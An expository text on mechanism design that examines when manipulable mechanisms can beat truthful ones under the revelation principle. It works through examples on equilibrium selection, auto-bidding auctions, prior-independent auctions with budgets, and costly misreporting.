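### Why insist on dominant strategies?

Azevedo and Budish list several reasons why designers want honesty to be a dominant strategy, even if it lowers welfare somewhat. One is robustness. The counterpart of the Boston mechanism for three students works if nine in ten students have strong preferences, but if only half do, a student with mild preferences who expects the others to be honest gains 0.1 by lying. If honesty is a dominant strategy, she can't gain by lying and doesn't need to find out what the others will do. The school district also learns which schools families really want. New York closed some schools that were unpopular in the submitted rankings.

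Another reason is fairness. Boston's superintendent at the time, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategy-proof mechanism "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. The 2006 study of Boston found evidence that some parents paid close attention to how many seats each school had, while others made avoidable mistakes. As many as a fifth of applicants chose as their first and second choices two schools that each had more first-choice applicants than seats, so the second school was bound to be full before it considered them. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda reply that this does not prove the families were naive, since they may reasonably have expected one of the schools to be less popular.

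They also dispute that naive students, who always rank honestly, must lose. Suppose each school has two seats and there are six students, four strong and two mild, and one of the mild students is naive. The other mild student ranks the second school first and gets 0.4. Her choice raises everyone else's chance of getting into the first school. Each strong student, naive or not, expects 0.36, and the naive mild student expects 0.32. Deferred acceptance would give each student 1/3, so only the naive mild student does worse.

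Neighbourhood priorities can strengthen this reply. Under the Boston mechanism, a family that wants to use its priority at a local school must usually rank that school first and give up its best chance at other schools. This leaves more room at good schools for children from other areas. Under deferred acceptance, the family can try for a better school without losing its local priority.

Total welfare in the six-student example is 2.16, compared with 2 under deferred acceptance, so a designer who cares only about the total would accept the naive student's loss. A designer who wants to protect families that cannot strategise would not accept it, and the right benchmark for her is the best mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

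## Checking which equilibrium is assumed

The truthful counterpart reproduces the one equilibrium the designer started from. It may have other equilibria, and in some of them the players may lie and end up much worse off.

Even the second-price auction has an equilibrium with lower welfare than truthful bidding. Suppose Ben always bids 1, whatever his value, and Ana always bids 0. Ben wins and pays nothing, so he has no reason to change. Ana could win only by bidding more than 1, and she would then pay 1, which is at least as much as the item is worth to her. These strategies therefore form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Ben always gets the item, so average welfare is 1/2, compared with 2/3 under truthful bidding.

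Someone who claims that a manipulable mechanism achieves higher welfare than truthful ones may be comparing each mechanism's worst equilibrium. The revelation principle does not rule out such a claim.

### Only an optimist can always rely on the principle

Whitmeyer works out which designers can safely consider only truthful mechanisms. The designer knows the prior and scores each mechanism based on the payoffs she would get in its equilibria. The score can be the worst payoff, the best, or something in between, as long as it changes continuously with the payoffs. Whitmeyer proves that truthful direct mechanisms are enough in every setting if and only if the score is always the best equilibrium payoff. The "if" part is the ordinary revelation principle, since the designer can build a truthful direct mechanism that reproduces the outcome of the best equilibrium. The "only if" part is new,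 and a two-player example explains it.

Ana and Ben each have a type of 0 or 1, independent and equally likely. The outcome is a pair of labels, one for each player, and in the direct mechanism the labels are their reports. Each player gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The designer gets 3 if both tell the truth, 1 if both lie, and 0 if only one lies.

Telling the truth is an equilibrium, because a player who lied alone would lose 1. Lying is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to decide whether to lie. Each then has an even chance of matching the other whatever she does, so nobody can gain by changing. The designer expects

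1/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.

In every remaining equilibrium, each player also tells the truth half the time on average. For example, both might always report 0. These equilibria are worth 1 as well, so the designer gets either 3 or 1.

Now suppose each player can also send a third message, C, which makes her label C. The designer gets 1 whenever a label is C. A player's utility depends on both messages as follows.

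| | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Send C | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Sending C is better than lying in every column, so nobody lies. Telling the truth is then better than sending C in both remaining columns, so truth-telling is the only equilibrium, and the designer gets 3.

No direct mechanism can do the same. The designer gets 3 only if both labels match the players' types, so each of the four combinations of types needs its own outcome. A direct mechanism has only four combinations of reports, so none is left to produce an outcome with C. A direct mechanism that gives the designer 3 must therefore be the original mechanism, perhaps with the meanings of some reports swapped, so it also has the equilibria worth 1.

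The designer can get rid of those equilibria if she accepts less than 3. For example, she could ignore Ben's report slightly more than half the time and set his label to C. In those cases Ana gains 1 by telling the truth, which outweighs anything she could gain by matching a lie in the other cases. Ana therefore always tells the truth, Ben matches her, and the designer gets just under 2 on average. Whitmeyer proves that some loss is unavoidable, because any direct mechanism that comes close to 3 in its best equilibrium also has an equilibrium worth close to 1.

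Nobody lies in the mechanism with the extra message C, and nobody sends C. The mechanism does better because C is available, so the example does not support the idea that a designer should tolerate lying.

### When the players' welfare is at stake

Whitmeyer's theorem covers designers with any objective, and the designer in this proof has a goal other than the players' welfare. Ana and Ben each get 0 whether both tell the truth or both lie, so a designer who cared only about their welfare would be indifferent between the two. They do worse only in equilibria where they sometimes fail to match.

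*Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1989) shows that in other cases, the choice of equilibrium can affect welfare. In a version of its first example, with numbers added here, Ben values an item at 0.5, and Ana values it at 1 or 0 with equal probability. There are no payments. Ana gets the item if she reports 1, and Ben gets it if she reports 0. With honest reports, average welfare is 0.75. But Ana loses nothing by reporting 1 when she values the item at 0, so always reporting 1 is also an equilibrium, with average welfare of only 0.5.

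Giving Ben an extra message, "swap", removes the bad equilibrium. If he says "swap", he gets the item when Ana reports 1, and she gets it when she reports 0. If Ana always reported 1, Ben would say "swap" and get the item every time, so Ana would want to report 0 whenever she valued it. Palfrey and Srivastava consider only strategies without randomisation, and two such equilibria remain. In one, Ana is honest and Ben does not swap, and in the other, Ana always lies and Ben always swaps. Both give the item to whoever values it more.

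The mechanism with "swap" achieves 0.75 in its worst equilibrium, while the direct mechanism achieves 0.5 in its worst, so a claim that the first gives higher welfare can be correct if it compares worst equilibria. But the direct mechanism also achieves 0.75 when Ana is honest. No equilibrium can exceed the second best, so extra messages can only protect the designer against getting less.

### Full implementation

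A mechanism *fully implements* a rule if all of its equilibria give the outcomes the rule prescribes. In 1977 Eric Maskin found a condition that a rule must satisfy to be fully implemented when players know one another's types. Two years later, Dasgupta and colleagues pointed out that the revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, so that mechanism may not fully implement the rule.

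Repullo (1985), in *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information*, gives an example of a direct mechanism in which honesty is not the only dominant strategy. Each of two players has a type for which her report affects the other player's utility but not her own, so lying is also dominant for that type. If both players have these types, each gets 2 when both are honest and 4 when both lie. The original mechanism had one more message for each player, which made the intended strategy the only dominant one.

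But Repullo also proved that the direct mechanism adds no new Bayes-Nash outcomes in such cases. If Ana reports honestly, the direct mechanism sends her dominant message from the original mechanism, which is at least as good for her as any other message. She is therefore willing to lie only if lying does equally well, and then she would also have been willing to send the corresponding message in the original mechanism. So every equilibrium of the direct mechanism matches an equilibrium of the original. In Repullo's example, both players lying was also an equilibrium of the original mechanism, although lying was not dominant there.

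So if a manipulable mechanism has dominant strategies, its truthful counterpart does at least as well, even when we judge both by their worst Bayes-Nash equilibrium. This result does not apply to the mechanism with C because truth-telling is not dominant in it. A player who expects the other to lie does better by sending C.

Extra messages do not always help. Palfrey and Srivastava consider three voters who choose between A and B by majority. Suppose each voter independently prefers B with probability 0.8. Voting honestly is a dominant strategy, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to vote for B whatever their preference, because no single vote can change the result. On average, 2.52 voters get their preferred candidate under honest voting, compared with 2.4 when everyone votes for B.

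To break up this equilibrium, the designer would need a message that gets an A supporter her candidate when the other two ballots are for B. Two honest voters both vote for B with probability 0.64, so when the others are honest, the message would get her A at least 64 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for an honest vote. She would use the message even then, which would destroy the honest equilibrium the designer wanted to keep.

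Full implementation requires a message that someone would want to send if the players were lying, but that nobody would want to send if they were honest. In *Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies*, Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) call the formal version of this condition *Bayesian monotonicity* and prove that it is necessary.

A modified revelation principle holds under this stricter standard. In *Implementation via Augmented Revelation Mechanisms*, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1990) proved that if some mechanism fully implements a rule, then so does one that asks players for their types and offers extra messages. A designer worried about bad equilibria can therefore start from a truthful mechanism and add messages, as in the examples with C and "swap".

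### Will the players settle on honesty anyway?

A defender of direct mechanisms can reply that honesty is a natural focal point. When Ana has to report her value, the true answer is the obvious one, and she may expect Ben to see it the same way. They would reach the equilibrium in which both lie only if each expected the other to lie for no particular reason.

Many bad equilibria also depend on strategies that make little sense. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Voting for B is weakly dominated for an A supporter, since her vote matters only when the others are split. Ben's constant bid of 1 in the second-price auction is also weakly dominated. Palfrey and Srivastava prove that if players avoid such strategies, then for any truthful mechanism a designer can build a mechanism whose only equilibrium outcomes are those of the truthful one.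 They assume at least three players, each with preferences over outcomes that depend only on her own type, along with some milder conditions. Their general mechanism is complicated, because each player must report her type, make a second report about herself or someone else, name a number that settles ties, and request an outcome.

A slight dislike of lying may also be enough. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) studies players who know one another's types and have an arbitrarily small preference for honesty. Under a condition on the available punishments, simple mechanisms can then fully implement any rule. Such a preference would stop Ana from asking for the unwanted item, which she values at 0, but it would not stop Ana and Ben from both lying in Whitmeyer's example, where being the only honest player lowers a player's payoff by 1.

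Repullo objects to assuming that players will choose the intended equilibrium. In his example, both players prefer the equilibrium in which they lie, so they have good reason to move to it. This weakens the focal-point argument, but it need not be a problem for a designer who cares only about the players' welfare, which doubles when they lie.

A payment is a more dependable solution. If Ana must pay Ben 0.01 whenever she reports 1, she no longer wants to ask for an item she values at 0. Reporting truthfully is then her only best choice, and average welfare is 0.75 without any extra message.

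Whitmeyer proves a general result of this kind. Suppose the designer knows the prior, types are independent, each player cares only about her own type and the outcome, and payments are unrestricted and are subtracted from utility. Then for any equilibrium of any mechanism that the players are willing to join, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest reporting and which gives the designer a payoff as close to the original as she likes. The probability of each outcome also comes arbitrarily close to the original, so welfare does too.

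The construction first changes the rule slightly, so that honesty is strictly better than any lie when the others are honest. It then adds side bets. Suppose Ana and Ben each have two equally likely types, 0 and 1. Ben pays Ana a fixed sum if their reports match, and Ana pays Ben the same sum if they differ. If Ben is honest, he reports each type half the time, so the bet is worth nothing to Ana on average whatever she reports, and it doesn't change her incentive to be honest.

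If Ben reported 1 more than half the time, Ana would want to report 1 as well, and Ben would then want to switch to 0. With large enough bets, equilibrium therefore requires each report to occur about as often as it would if both players were honest. Ana's utility depends on what Ben reports, not on whether it is true, so she is in nearly the same position as if he were honest. Honesty is then strictly best for her, and the same reasoning applies to Ben.

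This solution may require large bets. The proof also gives the players different stakes, so one player's loss need not equal the other's gain, and someone must cover the difference. A school district that cannot charge for places and a designer who must balance the budget in every case therefore cannot use the method. It also does not apply to the two-player example above, because Ana's utility there depends on whether Ben's report is true.

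### Worst equilibria in advertising auctions

The *price of anarchy* is the ratio of the optimal welfare to the welfare of a mechanism's worst equilibrium. A ratio of 2 means that every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare and that some come arbitrarily close to half. A manipulable mechanism can have a better ratio than a truthful one without contradicting the revelation principle, because the ratio depends only on the worst equilibrium.

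Research on online advertising contains several comparisons of this kind. In *auto-bidding*, an advertiser sets a goal, and software bids for her in a separate auction for each search query. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) survey this research in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*. In a common model, the software maximises the total value of the ads it wins, subject to a minimum ratio of value to spending. With a suitable choice of units, this means that its total payments may not exceed its total value. Unspent money does not count towards its objective. Welfare is the total value of the ads that all the advertisers win.

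Suppose Ana values two queries at 1 and 0.1, while Ben values them at 0 and 1. Welfare is highest, at 2, if Ana gets the first query and Ben the second. Now suppose that in a second-price auction Ana's software multiplies her values by 15 and bids 15 and 1.5, while Ben's software bids his true values. Ana wins both queries and pays 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which is within her limit of 1.1. Ben cannot win the second query because he would have to pay 1.5 for it, and it is worth only 1 to him. This is an equilibrium with a welfare of 1.1. As Ana's value for the second query approaches zero, the ratio of the highest possible welfare to the equilibrium welfare approaches 2. The same auction has another equilibrium with a welfare of 2, in which Ben bids 2 for the second query and Ana cannot afford to outbid him.

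Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, found that non-truthful auctions cannot offer better guarantees than truthful ones without randomisation. The second-price and first-price auctions both have a price of anarchy of exactly 2, and under natural assumptions no other auction without randomisation does better.

With two bidders, randomisation changes this. In the *randomised first-price auction*, a bidder wins outright if her bid is at least 1.4 times the other. Otherwise the winner is drawn at random, with better odds for the higher bidder. Equal bids have equal chances, and a bid 1.2 times the other wins about 77 per cent of the time. The winner pays her own bid. Liaw and colleagues compared this auction with one that assigns queries the same way but charges truthful prices. The table shows what Ana must pay to be certain of winning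 the second query when Ben is willing to bid up to his value of 1.

| Auction | Ana's cost for the second query | Price of anarchy with two bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 1 | 2 |
| First-price | just over 1 | 2 |
| Randomised, truthful prices | about 1.02 | at least 1.98 |
| Randomised first-price | 1.4 | at most 1.8 |

Ana's limit is 1.1, so she can afford to take the query from Ben in the first three auctions but not in the fourth.

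A different choice of threshold lowers the ratio of the randomised truthful auction to about 1.9. An earlier truthful auction, from Mehta's *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022), guarantees a ratio of about 1.89. That figure is only an upper limit on the auction's ratio, so comparing it with 1.8 does not prove that every truthful auction is worse. The advantage also disappears in large markets. As the number of bidders grows, no auction that treats them alike can guarantee a ratio below 2, even if it is randomised or non-truthful.

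Budgets weaken the guarantees. In *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints*, Liaw, Mehta and Zhu (2023) found that the first-price auction's ratio can then be as high as the number of bidders, and that no deterministic auction does better. If no query is worth more to a bidder than her budget, the ratio is again at most 2. The randomised first-price auction still guarantees a ratio of at most 1.8 for two bidders.

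The ratio also depends on how the software is allowed to bid. In the first-price auction, the bad equilibrium requires Ana to bid almost nothing for the first query and slightly more than 1 for the second. If the software had to multiply all her values by the same number, a bid of 1.05 for the second query would mean bidding and paying 10.5 for the first. Liaw and colleagues note that under this restriction the first-price auction always reaches the optimum in equilibrium.

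Choosing a better equilibrium is not always possible. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that in second-price auctions, finding an equilibrium even slightly better than the worst is NP-hard. The result also implies that in some cases the best equilibrium achieves little more than half the optimal welfare.

The word "truthful" has an unusual meaning in these comparisons. Liaw and colleagues call an auction truthful if a bidder who maximised her value minus the price would do best to bid her value. The bidding software does not maximise this difference, so Ana's software could bid 15 times her value in a "truthful" second-price auction.

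*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) asks instead whether advertisers can gain by misreporting their constraints to the software. Neither the first-price nor the second-price auction is truthful by this standard, according to earlier work cited in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026). The better ratio of 1.8 therefore does not show that a mechanism in which advertisers lie can outperform a truthful one.

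The revelation principle's truthful counterpart to the randomised first-price auction would ask advertisers for their values, their constraints and what they know about one another, then place their equilibrium bids for all the queries together. If they reported honestly, it would match the auction's welfare. A designer worried about the worst equilibrium would still have to check for equilibria in which advertisers misreport.

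## Checking what the designer knows about the players

In most manipulable mechanisms, the equilibrium strategies depend on the prior, so the designer needs to know the prior to build the truthful counterpart. If the players know the prior but she must fix one set of rules without knowing it, she cannot build that counterpart, and the proof of the revelation principle does not apply.

Hartline's *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) gives the example of eBay, which uses the same rules for every kind of item and lets each seller choose a price or an auction. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies a planner in the same position who cannot use payments. Its solution is not strictly truthful, because people occasionally misreport in equilibrium.

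The goal of *prior-independent* design is a single mechanism that does well whatever the prior is. For each prior, we take the highest welfare that a designer who knew the prior could achieve and divide it by the welfare in the mechanism's equilibrium. The mechanism's guarantee is the largest of these ratios, so 1 is perfect and higher numbers are worse.

A designer can often achieve just as much welfare without knowing the prior. The second-price auction, for example, reaches the highest possible welfare under every prior. A manipulable mechanism can guarantee higher welfare than a truthful one only where payments like those in the second-price auction do not work, for example because the bidders cannot afford them.

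### An auction for bidders with limited budgets

Feng and Hartline study the sale of one item to bidders who all have the same budget, which the designer knows. The bidders draw their values independently from one distribution. The designer knows only that this distribution is *regular*, which here means that higher values are never more likely than lower ones.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a budget of 1 and values uniform between 0 and 5.5. In a second-price auction, anyone with a value above 1 can bid only 1. About two-thirds of the time, both values exceed 1, so both bid 1 and a coin toss decides who wins. Average welfare is 3.17, compared with 3.67 if the bidder with the higher value always won.

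In an *all-pay auction*, the highest bidder wins, but everyone pays their own bid. A coin toss again settles ties. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value *v* below 2 bids *v*²/11, and a bidder with a higher value bids the whole budget of 1. To check this, suppose Ana's value is below 2 and she bids as if it were *r*. She wins with probability *r*/5.5 and pays *r*²/11, so her expected utility is (2*vr* − *r*²)/11, which is highest at *r* = *v*. If her value is exactly 2, her expected utility is 4/11 whether she bids 4/11 or 1. If her value is above 2, she prefers to bid 1.

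The item now goes to the wrong person only if both values are above 2, and average welfare is 3.43. No mechanism that respects the budgets can do better, even if its designer knows the prior. As in bilateral trade, the chance of winning at each value determines what each type pays on average. If the bidder with the higher value always won, a bidder who values the item at 5.5 would have to pay 2.75. The designer must therefore *pool* some bidders, giving them the same chance of winning although their values differ.

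Pooling the highest values lowers the most that anyone has to pay. Pooling a middle range also loses welfare, but with a regular distribution it does not lower the highest payment. The best mechanism therefore pools only the top values, and only as many as the budget requires. Feng and Hartline credit this result to Eric Maskin, who showed in 2000 that the all-pay auction achieves the optimum for every regular distribution. Bidders who would otherwise bid more than the budget all bid exactly the budget, which pools the top values. The equilibrium is unique, so the designer need not worry about a worse one.

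In the truthful counterpart, players would report their values, and the mechanism would enter a bid of *v*²/11 for each report *v* below 2. That formula is right only if the highest possible value is 5.5. If it were 11, the equilibrium bid would be *v*²/22, and keeping the old formula would give players a reason to lie. For example, if Ana's value were 1 and her rival reported honestly, her best report would be 0.5.

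### The best truthful rule for two bidders

A truthful mechanism that ignores the prior must make honesty an equilibrium under every prior. With two bidders, this means that honesty must be a dominant strategy. If Ana could gain by lying when her value is *t* and Ben reports *w*, honesty would not be an equilibrium under a prior that puts nearly all its weight on *w* and the rest on *t*. Under that prior, when Ana's value is *t*, she is almost certain that Ben's is *w*, so she would lie.

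The argument fails with three bidders because all values come from the same distribution, so no prior can make Ana nearly certain that Ben's value is *w* and Cleo's is some other number. The argument also uses priors that are not regular, so Feng and Hartline require honesty under every common distribution, although they measure welfare only under regular ones.

They then find the best dominant-strategy mechanism for two bidders with uniform values by solving a linear program. With a budget of 1 and values up to 5.5, each bidder says whether her value is at least 2. Anyone who says yes pays 1, a yes beats a no, and a coin toss settles ties. Saying yes raises Ana's chance of winning by one half whatever Ben says, from 1/2 to 1 if he says no and from 0 to 1/2 if he says yes. That is worth the payment of 1 only if her value is at least 2, so answering honestly is a dominant strategy.

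This rule gives the item to the same person as the all-pay auction, apart from coin tosses, unless both values are below 2. When both are below 2, the all-pay auction gives the item to the person with the higher value, while this rule tosses a coin. This happens with probability (4/11)², or about 0.13, and choosing the person with the higher value raises the recipient's value by 1/3 on average. The all-pay auction's advantage is therefore 0.044.

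The dominant-strategy rule cannot copy the all-pay auction. A truthful price cannot depend on Ana's own report, so if the higher value always won and Ben's value were 1.5, she would have to pay 1.5 whenever she won, which is more than her budget. In the all-pay auction, her payment is based on an average over all the values Ben might have, so it can stay within her budget.

| Mechanism | Average welfare |
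|---|---|
| Coin toss | 2.750 |
| Second-price auction | 3.165 |
| Clinching auction | 3.338 |
| Best dominant-strategy mechanism | 3.386 |
| All-pay auction | 3.430 |
| Higher value always wins | 3.667 |

The ratio of 3.430 to 3.386 is 1.013. No truthful mechanism that ignores the prior can guarantee a better ratio, because it would have to outperform the best dominant-strategy mechanism in this example.

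### The clinching auction

The 1.013 figure limits how good truthful mechanisms can be. To show that they cannot be arbitrarily bad, Feng and Hartline analyse the *clinching auction*, which divides the item into lottery tickets and sells them at a rising price. A bidder can buy, or "clinch", only the tickets that would be left over if everyone else bought as many as they could afford.

Suppose Ana's value is 4 and Ben's is 2. Until the price of the full set of tickets reaches 1, either player can afford them all, so neither leaves any for the other. Above 1, neither can afford the full set, and each begins to clinch tickets. Ben drops out when the price reaches 2. By then each has paid a total of 1/2 for 3/8 of the tickets. Ana spends the rest of her budget on the remaining quarter, so she wins with probability 5/8.

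In the clinching auction, honesty is a dominant strategy, and the rules do not depend on the prior. Feng and Hartline prove that the auction achieves at least 1/*e* (about 37 per cent) of the optimal welfare for every regular distribution and any number of bidders.

The proof compares the auction with an easier problem, in which the designer may sometimes give away more than one item as long as she gives away one on average. Her best policy in that problem is to offer every bidder the same chance of winning at the same price, which only bidders whose values are above some threshold accept. Feng and Hartline show that a simplified clinching auction gives a bidder at the threshold at least 1/*e* times that chance, and that the full auction does at least as well. The worst case has one item and many bidders. The threshold bidder wins if none of her *n* − 1 rivals is above the threshold. Each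 rival is above it with probability 1/*n*, so she wins with probability (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which falls towards 1/*e* as *n* grows.

### How large is the revelation gap?

Feng and Hartline define the *revelation gap* as the best guarantee of any truthful mechanism divided by the best guarantee of any mechanism. The all-pay auction has a guarantee of 1, so in their setting the gap is at least 1.013 and at most *e*.

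The lower bound proves that a manipulable mechanism can beat every truthful one when only the players know the prior. But the improvement is only 1.3 per cent, and even a coin toss achieves 80 per cent of the optimum in the same example. The true gap could be much larger, because the bound comes from a single distribution, and a truthful mechanism that does well there may do badly elsewhere. Hartline's survey, published eight years later, still gives the same bounds, restated as the fraction of the best guarantee lost by requiring truthfulness, which is between 0.01 and 0.63.

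The survey also contains a much larger gap, for trade between a buyer and a seller. In the *random-proposer mechanism*, a coin toss selects one of them to name a price, and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose the value to Ana, the buyer, and the cost to Ben, the seller, are both uniform between 0 and 1. If Ana proposes, she offers half her value. The expected gain from trade is 1/8, which is the same as with a posted price of 1/2 and less than the second best of 9/64.

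The random-proposer mechanism's advantage appears when the designer doesn't know the scale of the values and costs. If they run from 0 to 100, a posted price of 1/2 produces an expected gain of only 0.25, because Ben almost always refuses. The random-proposer mechanism produces 12.5, because the traders adjust their offers to the scale. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline and Wang, 2025) points out that the mechanism can be run without knowing the prior.

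When values and costs are independent, choosing one of the two traders at random to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer always achieves at least half the second-best gain. Hartline attributes the argument to Ilya Segal. The trader who makes the offer does at least as well as she would in any other mechanism, including the second-best one. Each trader makes the offer half the time, so together they expect at least half of what the second-best mechanism would give them.

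Hartline proves that no truthful mechanism without a subsidy can guarantee any positive fraction of the second best. Some priors put all their weight on a single value *v* for Ana and a single lower cost *c* for Ben. A designer who knew *v* and *c* would set a price between them, and Ana and Ben would always trade. To guarantee a fraction *ρ* of the second best, a mechanism must therefore let every such pair trade with probability at least *ρ*. Honesty must also be a dominant strategy, for the same reason as in the auction.

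Suppose Ana and Ben are the pair least likely to trade, and their chance of trading is *ρ*. If Ana reported a value just above *c*, she would still trade with probability at least *ρ*. She would pay at most about *c* per trade, since a buyer who really had that value must be willing to take part. Honesty must therefore give her at least *ρ*(*v* − *c*), and the same holds for Ben. But their trade creates only *ρ*(*v* − *c*) in total, so without a subsidy *ρ* must be zero.

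This is the strongest result in favour of manipulable mechanisms under an unknown prior, but it assumes that the designer knows nothing about the likely values. Hartline cites a 2008 result by Preston McAfee that, if the median cost is below the median value, any posted price between the two achieves at least half the first-best gain. A designer who can name one such price already has a truthful mechanism with that guarantee.

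Manipulable mechanisms can also guarantee more revenue. Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, consider a seller with one buyer and one sample from the distribution of the buyer's value. The buyer knows the distribution but has not seen the sample. For regular distributions, a standard class in work on revenue, they found a manipulable mechanism whose expected revenue is within a factor of 1.835 of what the seller could earn by knowing the distribution. No truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below 1.957.

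*Pricing with an Informed Buyer* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) later improved the result for a narrower class of distributions that includes the uniform and exponential. Its mechanism guarantees about 79 per cent of the optimal revenue, while Hartline reports that truthful mechanisms can guarantee at most about 65 per cent. In a simple version that guarantees 77 per cent, the buyer decides, before seeing the sample, whether to agree to pay 82 per cent of it. She accepts if her value is above the expected price, which is 82 per cent of the distribution's mean, so the seller can base the price on the mean without knowing it.

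### Letting an informed player choose

Whitmeyer gives an example in which the players' types leave out information the designer needs. Ben's type is 0 or 1, and the designer must choose outcome 0 or 1. The designer and Ana each get 1 if the outcome matches Ben's type and 0 otherwise. Ben prefers outcome 0 whatever his type. There are two possible priors. Ben is type 0 with probability 0.8 under one, and type 1 with probability 0.8 under the other. Ana and Ben know which prior is correct, but the designer does not.

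If the designer lets Ana choose, Ana picks the more likely type, and the designer expects 0.8 under either prior. A direct mechanism cannot achieve this, because Ana has no type to report and Ben's report is useless. He would always send whichever report made outcome 0 most likely. If the designer always chooses outcome 0, she expects 0.8 under one prior and 0.2 under the other. The most she can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a coin.

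The designer's payoff here is the same as Ana's, so the example does not directly concern social welfare. But if outcome 0 is worth only 0.1 to Ben, the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities is at least 0.8 when Ana chooses, while a direct mechanism can guarantee only 0.55. Letting Ana choose does better, without anyone lying, because her choice depends on her knowledge of the prior, which a report of her type would not reveal.

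A designer who judged each mechanism by its result under the most favourable prior would not mind, since always choosing outcome 0 also gives her 0.8 under one of the priors. Whitmeyer proves that for the revelation principle to hold in every setting with an unknown prior, the designer must be optimistic in this way about the prior and also optimistic about which equilibrium the players choose.

Even this is not enough if the possible priors give some type different beliefs about the other players. Whitmeyer constructs a setting in which that type prefers honesty under one prior and lying under another, so no direct mechanism that is truthful under both can match the best manipulable one. If at least two players have two or more types each, and every combination of types is possible, any two different priors give some type different beliefs, so the principle can hold in every setting only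 if the designer knows the prior.

### Asking the players for the prior

A defender of the revelation principle can reply that these comparisons define a type too narrowly. If Ana knows the prior and the designer doesn't, that knowledge is part of her private information, and she should report it in a direct mechanism. Whitmeyer shows that this restores the principle, again for a designer who expects the players to play the equilibrium the designer likes best.

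In the example, the designer asks Ana which prior is correct and chooses the more likely type. Ana wants the outcome to match, so she answers honestly. In the all-pay auction, each bidder reports both a value and a distribution, and the designer enters the bid that a bidder with that value would make under that distribution. Honesty is an equilibrium by the usual proof, and welfare is the same as in the original auction. The manipulable auction therefore beats only truthful mechanisms that ask for values alone.

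But once players can report the prior, the designer can do far more than copy existing auctions, because she can ask each player about the others and compare the answers. Caillaud and Robert (2005), in *Implementation of the revenue-maximizing auction by an ignorant seller*, describe an auction in which the winner offers a payment and another bidder who knows the distribution of the winner's value can challenge it. The seller gets the same result as in the revenue-maximising auction without knowing any of the distributions. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (2025) notes that when all buyers share one distribution, the other buyers' reports reveal it, and the seller can take the entire social welfare as revenue.

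Feng and Hartline reject such cross-reporting mechanisms as "fragile and impractical" because these mechanisms rely too literally on the model of Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Suppose a designer cancels the sale whenever two bidders report different distributions. If Ana believes values go up to 5.5, Ben believes they go up to 6.05, and both report honestly, nobody gets the item. In the all-pay auction, the same disagreement makes Ana bid 10 per cent more than Ben when they have the same value below 2. Apart from the ties at the top, the item then goes to the wrong person only if their values are within about 5 per cent of each other.

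This objection does not apply to the truthful counterpart of the all-pay auction, which converts each bidder's report into a bid without comparing it with anyone else's. It handles the disagreement as well as the original auction does. Its drawback is that bidders must describe a whole distribution instead of just naming a bid.

The all-pay auction also depends on what the bidders know. Feng, Hartline and Li acknowledge that truthful prior-independent mechanisms work even if nobody knows the prior, while manipulable ones generally require the players to know something about it. In the pricing mechanism of Tang and colleagues, a buyer who doesn't know the mean cannot tell what she is agreeing to pay, and we cannot clearly predict from theory what she will do. A claim that a manipulable mechanism does better when the designer doesn't know the prior therefore needs evidence that the players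 know something about it that the designer doesn't.

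## Checking whether every lie is possible and free

The standard proof assumes that each player could have sent any other type's message in the original mechanism without spending money or effort. This is reasonable for a sealed-bid auction, since anyone can write down any number. But a tax office asks for receipts and a university asks for exam results, so some lies are impossible and others take money or effort. A manipulable mechanism can then achieve higher welfare than any truthful one, even if the players play the intended equilibrium and the designer knows the prior.

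### A permit that everyone wants

Suppose a city grants operating permits to factories and wants to know how good each factory's filter is. Filters are grade 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the best, and each grade is equally likely. Each owner reports a grade, and an inspector checks it. The inspector rejects any report that is below the true grade or two grades above it, but misses an exaggeration of one grade. An owner of type 1 can therefore report 1 or 2, type 2 can report 2 or 3, and type 3 can report only 3.

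A permit is worth 1 to every owner. It harms the neighbours by 3 if the filter has grade 1 and benefits them by 1 otherwise. Granting a permit therefore lowers total welfare by 2 for type 1 and raises it by 2 for types 2 and 3. The city cannot use payments.

Suppose the city grants permits only to owners who report 3. Type 3 owners report honestly and type 2 owners exaggerate, so both get permits. Type 1 owners cannot report 3, so they get none. Average welfare is (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3, which is the first best.

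Now consider any truthful mechanism, and let *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ be the probabilities of a permit after reports of 1, 2 and 3. Type 1 will be honest only if *g*₁ ≥ *g*₂, and type 2 only if *g*₂ ≥ *g*₃. Average welfare is

(−2*g*₁ + 2*g*₂ + 2*g*₃)/3.

Since *g*₂ is no larger than *g*₁, the first two terms add up to at most zero. Welfare is therefore at most 2*g*₃/3, and so at most 2/3. The city can reach 2/3 by giving everyone a permit. This is the most any truthful mechanism can achieve, with or without randomisation, and half of what the manipulable rule achieves.

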